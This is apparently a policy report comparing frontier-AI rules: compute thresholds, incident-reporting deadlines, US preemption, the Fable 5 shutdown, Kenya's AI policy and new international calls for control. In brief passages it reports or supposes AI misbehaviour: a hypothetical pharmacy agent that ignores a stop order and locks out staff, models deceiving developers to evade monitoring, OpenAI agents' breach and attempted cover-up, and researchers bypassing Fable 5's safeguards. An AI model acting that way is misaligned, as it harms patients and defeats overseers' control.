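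The developer could cross the higher threshold without making the model any bigger. California and New York count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so another 7 × 10^25 FLOP of either would bring the model to the threshold. Training compute also depends on the model's design, since many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, its training would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

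All these thresholds count the total operations used in training. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly describes the Korean threshold as cumulative, but the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it in operations per second, which measures a computer's speed. Compute may not be the only condition in South Korea, since the draft rules combined it with risk-based criteria, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

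The Korean government chose its 10^26 threshold partly to match the American figure, which suggests that countries can align their rules by copying each other, without a treaty. Countries may soon have to choose a new number. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the state's definitions, and must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

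Compute is popular with lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with less compute. Some American bills would use a model's abilities instead. Abilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but whether a law applied would then depend on test results, and two institutes can get very different results from the same model.

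### One incident, several deadlines

Suppose an agent built on this model helps run a hospital pharmacy in Lyon. It ignores an instruction to stop and locks staff out of the medication system for several hours, and a patient dies. The developer, which has signed the EU code, learns the facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027. The last two columns show whether each deadline applies to the original model and to a version that further training has pushed above 10^26 FLOP.

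| Deadline | Rule | Recipient | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | California and New York, if people are still in imminent danger | Police or another suitable authority | No | Yes |
| Wednesday 3 February | EU code, if the disruption to critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible | EU AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Yes |
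| Thursday 11 February | EU code, for a death | EU AI Office | Yes | Yes |
| Tuesday 16 February | California | Office of Emergency Services | No, but the state encourages a report | Yes |
| No fixed date | South Korea | Science ministry | No | Probably |

The hospital regained its system within hours, so the two-day EU deadline would probably not apply. The two American states could still require reports about a death in France, because neither restricts its reporting duty to harm that occurs within the state. New York requires only that the model be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Chinese rules would matter if the hospital were in China, where operators of critical infrastructure may have as little as one hour to report a serious incident.

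Whether the developer has to report at all in California or New York depends on what "loss of control" means. Both laws cover loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, but neither defines the term. An agent that staff can't stop for a few hours would count under the UN Scientific Panel's broad definition, but not under the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control.

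If the patient had died because the model recommended the wrong dose, the death could still be a serious incident in the EU, where the definition includes deaths to which an AI system contributes indirectly. It would not be reportable in the two states, because nobody lost control of the model and the states' other main category, catastrophic risk, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

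The state laws are broader in one respect. They include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is probably the only category that could apply to the OpenAI agents' breach and attempted cover-up in July 2026, though OpenAI could dispute how much the episode showed about catastrophic risk.

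### How common is each kind of problem?

Duplication is the most common result. The frameworks that California and New York require cover the same ten topics in the same order, and much of the safety documentation for the EU code would overlap with them. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one, so a developer can write one document to New York's level of detail and publish it for both. The duplication is mostly harmless, and crosswalks between the sets of rules can reduce it.

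Both states can also reduce duplicate incident reports by designating a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements. A developer may then follow that instead of the state's reporting rules, though New York still requires a copy of each report. This option doesn't extend to foreign governments' rules, so a report to the EU AI Office would not count in either state.

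Differing definitions are nearly as common and more serious, because they can leave a regulator uninformed. Most people would call our pharmacy model a frontier model, but it isn't one under California law, and its fatal error may count as an incident in one place but not in another. A company can report under the broadest definition everywhere, but its lawyers may advise against volunteering information that could later be used against it in court.

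Differences in timing are common too, but usually manageable. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's, and both states allow it to correct the first report later. New York's deadline can start as soon as the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, while California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. Neither rule helps if a company is slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI was in July.

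Contradictions between rules seem rare. California's law doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states also define "deploy" to exclude giving a model to an outside evaluator, so a developer can let UK AISI test a model early without first publishing a report on it.

#### Disclosure and secrecy

Publishing details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and describing its training could help competitors. California and New York therefore let developers remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Both states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

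These exceptions prevent most conflicts between disclosure and secrecy, but an outsider in Nairobi may see that a company removed its test results for security reasons without being able to judge whether it needed to. The exceptions also have a gap for international companies. A developer may remove material to comply with "any federal or state law", but the disclosure laws don't mention foreign secrecy orders. A company under such an order would have to rely on another ground, such as trade secrets, which may not always apply.

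#### Would a federal law help?

Congress could remove the duplication between states by replacing their laws. A House draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would block states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also require audits every six months and allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. OpenAI similarly proposed copying the rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then overriding the states, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes as "reverse federalism."

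The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had not had a committee hearing by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate draft would go further, letting the federal government block unsafe models and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The Democrats' victory in the November elections has changed the likely outcome. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Stricter state laws would remain in force, but developers would still have to compare every state's law with the federal one.

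A federal law could also fail to qualify as a substitute. Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. California could accept that deadline in place of its own 15 days, but New York could not, because it requires reports within 72 hours. Unless Congress overrode New York's law, Moran's bill would give developers another deadline to meet.

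### Voluntary access and a forced withdrawal

While Congress debated, the White House created its own arrangement, starting with a presidential order on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). The order covers protecting government systems against AI-enabled attacks and working with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

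Under the order, security agencies build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to be "covered". If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days. It also explains that the 30 days end when the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. Semafor instead counts the 30 days back from the public release.

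Anthropic and OpenAI had already let the government test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence, but ten days later the government showed that it could stop a model without one.

#### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5, which added safeguards to a more restricted model called Mythos 5, to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

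The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the fullest account of the reasons. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government didn't publicly identify a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell which side was right about the danger.

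Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. In return, it agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It restored Mythos 5 only for approved American organisations.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Export controls usually apply to particular items or uses, such as building a weapon, but the Commerce Department suspended a whole online service without naming a prohibited use. The Harvard Law Review concludes that the department probably could not have listed the models themselves as controlled items, because the category that would have covered model weights came from a rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

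#### Is it a licensing system?

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, reviews these events and concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic.

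The description seems fair for the summer of 2026, although the Center for American Progress is a left-leaning advocacy group and two models are a small sample. OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and waited for approval before launching widely, which is roughly what a licence requires. A real licensing law would also give companies published criteria and a right to appeal, which this arrangement lacks.

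The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

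The James Madison Institute, which supports voluntary testing, argues that companies could show new models to CAISI a few weeks before release without any new law, and that a formal power to approve releases would become a political tool. But the administration used such a power in June without a new law. Clear legal limits would probably protect companies better than hoping the government never uses it again.

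### What did this mean for users and evaluators abroad?

The immediate harm to most foreign users was limited. They lost Fable 5 for nineteen days but could still use Anthropic's other models. The longer-term risk is greater for businesses that build a service around one American model, as Mondaq's *License To Model* warns. The warning comes from lawyers who advise such businesses and have a stake in the subject, but the June order shows the risk is real.

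Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* raises the possibility that developers could prepare for another order by checking their users' nationality. That might spare American customers, but it would be worse for everyone else, because a ban that cut off only foreigners could last much longer. In June, a ban on foreigners led Anthropic to cut off its American users as well, which gave both the company and the government a strong reason to end it quickly.

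Evaluators depend on access even more than customers do. On its face, an order against "any foreign national" also covered the staff of UK AISI and every other foreign institute. The June executive order creates a less obvious problem of timing, because it gives the American government an exclusive first look of up to 30 days. If a developer has planned 40 days between finishing a model and releasing it, and the government uses all 30, foreign testers get ten. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this exclusive first look as part of a shift that takes decisions about access out of open politics.

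Britain won back early access for UK AISI, which suggests that governments can negotiate exceptions. Kenya or South Korea would have less influence in Washington, and neither can read the framework to see what it allows.

The arrangement could also impose contradictory legal duties on a developer, which extra paperwork could not resolve. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If the Commission did so during another American ban, a developer would break US export law by giving European officials access and could face an EU fine for refusing. An American company would almost certainly obey the US government. No such conflict has happened yet, and the June ban ended before the Commission had this power.

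### What does compliance cost?

Few measurements exist of how much time or money compliance takes. In one of them, organisations spent a few hours on the OECD's revised questionnaire, but that questionnaire is voluntary and much simpler than any of these laws.

The best-known estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act are forecasts from 2021 for high-risk systems, not frontier models. In a study for the European Commission, researchers led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, split each duty into tasks and estimated the working time and other expenses. They estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain.

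The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used that study to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers objected that the Center had treated a worst case, a company that had not already done any of the required work, as normal. Both figures predate the Act's final rules for general-purpose models, so neither measures what a frontier developer pays today.

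Large frontier developers must share the full cost of running New York's new AI office, so each will receive a bill that gives an actual figure for one part of its compliance costs. The bill won't include the much larger cost of the developer's own staff, tests and delays.

Staff costs matter most for smaller companies. If complying takes 20 specialists who each cost $300,000 a year, the $6 million total would be 1.2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million and 12% for one with $50 million. California and New York avoid much of this problem by putting their heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk have no revenue threshold, so a small company that trained the 400-billion-parameter model would have to meet them. Few small companies can afford such a training run, but one with wealthy investors and few sales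 might.

### Can large developers just follow the strictest rule?

For most of the duties in the table, a large developer can meet the strictest rule everywhere, which is the usual reply to complaints about conflicting rules. A company could test its models as the EU requires, write its framework to New York's level of detail and prepare to report any serious incident within 24 hours. This one set of procedures would satisfy most of the requirements in Europe and both American states. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford this, and users in countries without AI laws would benefit too.

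The reply that developers can follow the strictest rules everywhere is weaker where "strictest" has no clear meaning. China's rules on forbidden content are very strict, but no developer would want to apply them in France. Developers would instead build a separate version for China or stay out of that market, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Companies can also respond to a strict rule by withholding a product. In 2024, Meta decided not to release in the EU a Llama model that could process images, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment there.

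The reply also fails for orders that restrict access. A developer can satisfy two testing laws by running more tests, but it can't obey a ban on foreign users while giving a foreign regulator the access it demands. Only the governments can settle such a conflict, by agreeing in advance that their official testers keep access even when the public loses it.

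## What does conflicting advice do to governments that must act on it?

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they still have to decide whether to require tests before release, what to allow with open-weight models, and who will do the checking. International bodies give them different answers. Sometimes only the wording differs, but often the recommendations have different aims, and then a government can't follow one without neglecting another.

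### Five advisers, three choices

None of the documents in the table is binding. Member governments last revised the OECD's Recommendation on AI in 2024. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The G7 wrote its code of conduct for developers, though governments can borrow from it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres makes proposals himself and through an advisory body, which published *Governing AI for Humanity* in 2024. Safety researchers have no common position, so the table uses the statement IDAIS scientists addressed to governments from Venice in 2024.

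| Adviser | Testing before release | Open-weight models | National or shared institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Manage risks at every stage; no fixed test | Invest in open-source tools; no rule on weights | No specific advice |
| UNESCO | Test systems that may threaten human rights before they reach the market | No specific advice | No specific advice |
| G7 code | Developers should test before and after release, partly with outsiders | Protect weights from theft; no position on publishing them | No specific advice |
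| UN Secretary-General | Safety and "red lines" as priorities; no detailed test | Open AI models are digital public goods | Shared training centres, computing power and funding |
| IDAIS scientists | Developers of the most capable models must first convince a national authority that they are safe | No common position | National authorities, joined by an international body |

UNESCO and the IDAIS scientists both recommend testing, but for different systems. UNESCO's members meant any system that might violate someone's rights, such as software that decides who gets a welfare payment. The scientists meant models above a capability threshold, which only a few companies can build. A law based on only one of these recommendations would miss most of what worries the other group.

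The advice on open-weight models is the hardest to reconcile. Guterres listed open AI models among "digital public goods" in a 2020 roadmap, because poorer countries can use and adapt them without paying a foreign company. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) countered in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that few studies had measured how much more harm people can do with these models than with existing tools.

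Few of the advisers help a small country decide whether to build its own institute. The UN Scientific Panel listed national and regional institutes as options without choosing between them. A regional institute would cost each country less and could hire specialists whom none of them could afford alone, but its members would have to agree on what to test first.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

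The advisers give different advice partly because of whom they serve. The OECD promotes economic growth and needs its mostly rich members to agree, so its principles are broad. The United States did not belong to UNESCO in 2021, so UNESCO's members could ask for stricter assessments without American consent. Several G7 countries host AI developers or hope to. Guterres answers to 193 states, most of which buy AI from abroad. The IDAIS scientists have no member states to satisfy and concentrate on the most severe risks.

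Their evidence differs too. UNESCO's members finished their text a year before ChatGPT appeared and had examples such as biased facial recognition in mind. The IDAIS scientists rely more on laboratory tests of recent models and on forecasts of what later ones will do.

A government can tell a factual disagreement from one about values by asking whether people would still disagree if they all had the same data. How much an open-weight model helps an attacker, for example, is a factual question. Researchers could test this by giving one group of volunteers a web browser and another group a browser plus the model, setting both the same task and having experts score the results. Suppose the model raised the success rate from 10% to 12%. A safety researcher might find that increase unacceptable for a model that nobody can withdraw once it's released, while a health ministry that can't afford a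 commercial model might accept it. More trials would make the 12% estimate more precise, but the two could still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

Compulsory testing raises questions of both evidence and values. Governments need evidence to judge whether tests before release predict what a model does afterwards. They also have to make a value judgement about who should bear the consequences when a test is wrong, the developer through a delay or the public through an accident.

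*AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024), a discussion paper from the UN Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, found that most frameworks remained abstract and gave few details on how to carry out their proposals. Governments can endorse several such frameworks without noticing a conflict until someone has to write a law or a budget.

### Kenya's many advisers

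Kenya is a good test case because it takes part in many of these efforts. Its staff helped design and score the Network's joint tests. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has served on Guterres's advisory body since 2023, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. President William Ruto was among the leaders who joined the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September 2026, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026).

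UNESCO gave Kenya some of its earliest detailed advice. Kenyan and UNESCO officials launched an assessment of the country's readiness for AI in June 2024, at a Nairobi forum with 13 ministers and more than 700 participants, according to the Kenya Delegation to UNESCO's *Kenya Hosts The Eastern Africa Sub-Regional Forum for Artificial Intelligence*. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) summarises the assessment as finding a need for comprehensive AI-specific regulation and for institutions and staff able to enforce it. The African Union's continental strategy went further on testing, proposing that governments scrutinise and approve AI applications before use. It also proposed that they set up national AI councils and certification bodies.

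Under Kenya's AI strategy, the government would start with "soft" regulation and trial schemes, then pass an AI law "as AI matures in Kenya". It would also create a national institute for AI risk and safety. Germany, the EU, Canada and Britain supported the work on the strategy. People the government interviewed for it complained that donors did little to coordinate their support for AI in Kenya, and that big technology companies had disproportionate influence.

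Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored an Artificial Intelligence Bill without waiting for the soft phase. The bill came before the Senate in early 2026 and would align Kenya with both the EU's AI Act and the national strategy, according to The Standard's *Senator Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. It would create a commissioner with the power to register and audit AI systems.

In July, the ICT ministry published a separate draft policy. iAfrica reports that the British High Commission supported the drafting and that KICTANet, a Kenyan network on technology policy, was the ministry's lead partner. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* reports that KICTANet also urged senators not to rush Nyamu's Bill through in its current form.

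| Advice or model | What Kenya has done by December 2026 | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO assessment: AI-specific rules and people to enforce them | Planned soft rules first and a law later | Trained regulators; no published number |
| African Union: approval before use, a national council | Proposed a council and a safety institute in the draft policy | Testers and computing power; no published budget |
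| EU AI Act: binding duties according to risk | Nyamu's Bill, which a Senate committee wants to shelve | A commissioner and two further bodies |
| Network: test in several languages | Wrote, translated and scored tasks in joint tests | Language and fraud specialists |
| Call for Control: independent evaluation of frontier models | Signed, with no matching Kenyan law | Access to foreign companies' models |

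#### Where the advice pulled apart

Kenya's advisers and officials disagree most openly about when to legislate. According to Khaleej Times, Thigo told a summit in Abu Dhabi that governments shouldn't rush because early laws could hold back innovation. His position fits the strategy, but UNESCO's assessment and the EU model point towards binding rules.

By 4 December, the Senate's ICT committee had sided with the slower approach, recommending that the Senate drop the Bill and wait for the national policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that committee members thought fines of up to 5 million shillings or a share of turnover, prison terms of up to two years and continuing compliance duties would drive local developers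 out of the market.

News of the rejection came less than four weeks after Ruto joined other leaders in calling for safety tests before companies deploy advanced AI. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Call is aimed at a handful of foreign developers, while the Bill would have reached Kenyan start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care or lending. Critics quoted in HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) warned that a start-up using a model such as Llama might be unable to supply the audit records the Bill required, because only the model's developer would have some of that information.

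Kenya could resolve much of this by giving different duties to companies that build models and companies that use them, as the OECD did with the questions in its revised Hiroshima framework. But Kenya has little leverage over companies that build frontier models. Under the draft policy, its rules would cover foreign companies whose systems affect people in Kenya, but a foreign developer that objected could withdraw its product.

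Accounts of what the safety institute should do also conflict. The Star's *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans data* (2026) describes an institute that would check high-risk systems for bias, security and ethical compliance before wide deployment. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes one that would attack models to find weaknesses, run benchmarks and track incidents. Checking whether a lender's software discriminates against women takes statisticians, loan records and knowledge of Kenyan law. Testing whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack takes security specialists, a lot of computing power and early access to the model. One institute could do both, but a small one would have to choose where to start, and the international advice supports either choice.

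The third tension is between owning an institute and sharing one. Ruto told a meeting of middle powers in New York that political sovereignty without technological ability risks becoming "dependency in practice". He proposed "shared sovereignty", in which countries pool what they can't afford alone and keep national control where accountability matters, according to KBC's *Ruto calls for stronger global cooperation on AI*. The draft policy emphasises Kenya's own institute, cloud services and computing power. Kenya can pursue both aims by testing local applications itself and sharing the cost of testing frontier models with its neighbours. Eswatini has already launched an AI standards centre meant to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments, according to Omelo, in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*.

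#### Who would pay?

Kenya's government expects its AI strategy to cost about 152 billion shillings ($1.18 billion) over five years, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. That is about 30 billion shillings a year for everything from data centres to schools. Yet Capital FM found no dedicated allocation for the strategy in the 2026/27 budget.

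Kenyan AI research depends mostly on foreign grants and multinational companies, according to Thiga (2026) in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*. In September, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic that covers safety evaluation, but it included no funding, computing power or timetable, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*. An institute that depends on a developer for access and on donors for salaries may find it hard to criticise either.

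The public record has large gaps. Kenya has published no budget or staff numbers for the proposed institute and has taken no documented position on when developers should be allowed to release open weights. OECD and African Union experts met the ICT minister, William Kabogo, in Nairobi in March 2026, but Capital FM's *Kabogo calls for responsible AI governance to unlock Africa’s digital economy* (2026) reports mainly the minister's views and no specific advice from the experts. It is also unclear whether the senators who opposed the Bill considered any international recommendation, since concern for start-ups is enough to explain their decision.

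Even the institute's status is uncertain. Adan and colleagues wrote that Kenya's institute in the Network had a permanent team, but the July draft still proposes to create a Kenya AI Safety Institute. Most likely, officials already do the work and the policy would give them a formal organisation.

### How recommendations get lost

Delay is the easiest problem to document. Kenya planned to finish its AI policy by June 2026, according to Techweez's *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026). The ministry published a draft in July and took comments until 4 August, and the policy was still unfinished in early December. The Senate committee now wants any law to wait for the policy, so the policy's delay also delays the law.

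Governments also adopt the parts of a recommendation that suit them. In its strategy, Kenya accepted UNESCO's advice about building capacity but postponed the comprehensive regulation. It planned compulsory ethical impact assessments, which UNESCO promotes, but only for AI in the public sector. A private lender could therefore use a system without the assessment that a ministry would have to do first. Starting with the public sector is defensible, since a government can supervise its own purchases more easily than a whole market. But a count of countries that had "adopted" UNESCO's advice would probably include Kenya without showing what the country left out.

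Some of the new institutions would have duties without the powers to carry them out. The lawyers Issaias and Khaoma note in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* (2026) that the draft policy creates no binding obligations. Until parliament passes a law, the safety institute could ask a company for a model but couldn't require the company to provide it. Kambua reports in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* (2026) that CIPESA, a research group on technology policy in eastern and southern Africa, raised a similar concern about the proposed AI council and wanted it to have explicit authority to conduct audits, demand information and enforce the rules.

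CIPESA also noticed that the ministry's draft promised a new AI law without mentioning that the Senate already had a Bill. Together, the two proposals would add a commissioner, an authority, an advisory committee, a council, a steering committee and a safety institute to the existing regulators for data protection and communications. The cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June to coordinate policy. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from Strathmore University in Nairobi, calls the committee an important step but says its value depends on whether it connects ministers with technical and regulatory staff. The committee could also become another body to consult.

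Duplicated reporting is harder to prove. Kenya worked with UNESCO on an assessment of its laws, skills and infrastructure, and its entry in the OECD's policy database covers its AI priorities, oversight and performance indicators. The two overlap, but a database entry may take an official only an afternoon. Nobody has published how much time Kenyan staff spend on such reports, so the burden on a ministry with few AI specialists could be anything from trivial to serious.

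### Rules without a hierarchy

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with none of them in charge. Robert Keohane and David Victor developed the idea in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). They placed regime complexes between a single comprehensive institution and complete fragmentation. In climate policy, the ozone treaty, the World Bank, clubs of large economies and bilateral deals all affected emissions, in addition to the UN climate treaty.

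They explained them by governments' interests, uncertainty and links between issues. Governments that want different things rarely agree on one institution. Governments unsure what a commitment will cost prefer small agreements that they can change. A deal on one subject, such as trade, can also make a deal on another easier.

Keohane and Victor argued that a regime complex could work better than any comprehensive treaty that governments were likely to accept. It can adapt as knowledge changes, and it lets willing countries move first. These advantages are greatest where governments differ widely in their interest in a commitment and their ability to carry it out. AI fits this description well, since Kenya and the United States could hardly take on the same testing duties.

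However, their argument depends on six qualities: coherence, accountability, clear rules, durability, good knowledge and fairness. AI governance does fairly well on knowledge, thanks to the UN Scientific Panel, the Safety Report and the joint tests. It does worse on clarity, because even "loss of control" has competing definitions. Kenya's two unconnected proposals for an AI law show how incoherence can spread from international bodies to a national government, though Kenyan politics probably contributed at least as much.

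Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) applied similar reasoning to AI in *Fragmentation and the Future*. They thought a central institution would be more efficient and have more political weight, but might be slow, brittle and unable to combine strict rules with wide membership. A badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

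### Experiment or escape?

Supporters of overlapping institutions say the overlap allows experiments. If they are right, we should see different bodies try different methods, compare the results and drop what fails. This happens within some bodies. The Network changed its scoring procedure between joint exercises, and the OECD revised its Hiroshima questionnaire.

Conflicting advice can serve as an experiment only if someone compares the outcomes, and no body has the job of checking whether countries that followed UNESCO's advice did better than those that followed the OECD's. Juha Heikkilä, an AI adviser at the European Commission, called for ways to track how well governments put recommendations and rules into practice, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

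Kenya's indicators show how easily such tracking can go wrong. The government plans to measure its progress on safety partly by the number of standards and regulations it adopts, but that number would rise even if two ministries adopted overlapping rules. Another indicator is a fall in reported AI incidents, which could result from a bad reporting system, while a good new one would probably increase the number reported.

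The opposing claim is that overlap helps powerful actors avoid rules they dislike. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that strong states benefit when international law is fragmented, because they can move an issue to another forum when they don't like the outcome, while weaker states struggle to organise across many forums. Some recent behaviour fits this argument. The United States stayed out of the Paris declaration but endorsed the weaker one in New Delhi. OpenAI asked California to accept the EU code or a federal agreement in place of the state's own rules, which would have let companies choose.

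Smaller countries choose forums too. The Standard describes Kenya as favouring multilateral forums because it has more influence there than in bilateral talks with major powers. In December 2025, Kenya led countries at the UN Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI and the environment, but negotiators removed the references to the water and energy that AI systems use after Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected. Moving everything into one universal body would not have helped Kenya, since the same three governments would have taken part.

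Both claims therefore have some support, but for different kinds of decision. Overlap seems to help with test methods, where institutes can compare results and a government loses little by admitting that another country's approach works better. The forum argument is stronger for binding limits, because a government or company with an alternative can refuse a strict rule. Kenya can also choose among forums, but it has fewer specialists to send to them, and leaving one doesn't change what a developer in San Francisco has to do.

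## Would a new international institution help, and would the major powers accept it?

A country without a leading AI developer has little influence over those abroad, so a group of leaders tried acting together. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026, the day the UN Scientific Panel released its brief on loss of control. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which ten AI companies also signed.

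### What governments and companies signed

In the Call for Control, leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to explore such an institution that same day, according to WAM.

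Only a government can make a test mandatory, but the leaders addressed the first request to companies and did not promise to pass such laws at home. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* points out that the leaders also didn't ask anyone to stop or slow research.

Twenty-two leaders had signed by the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Their countries in the table come from the list the President published that day, which remained open to other signatories. The Paris names come from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

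| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
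| Civil society | None | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | Signatories will study a mechanism for cooperation |

France is the only government that signed in Paris but was not on the Call's launch list. The United States, China and Britain signed neither text. Google and Meta also did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), so only some of the leading developers have signed it.

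The Paris signatories made three commitments, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) describes in the most detail:

- They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with special attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
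- Developers will report their models' known abilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and keep a way to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
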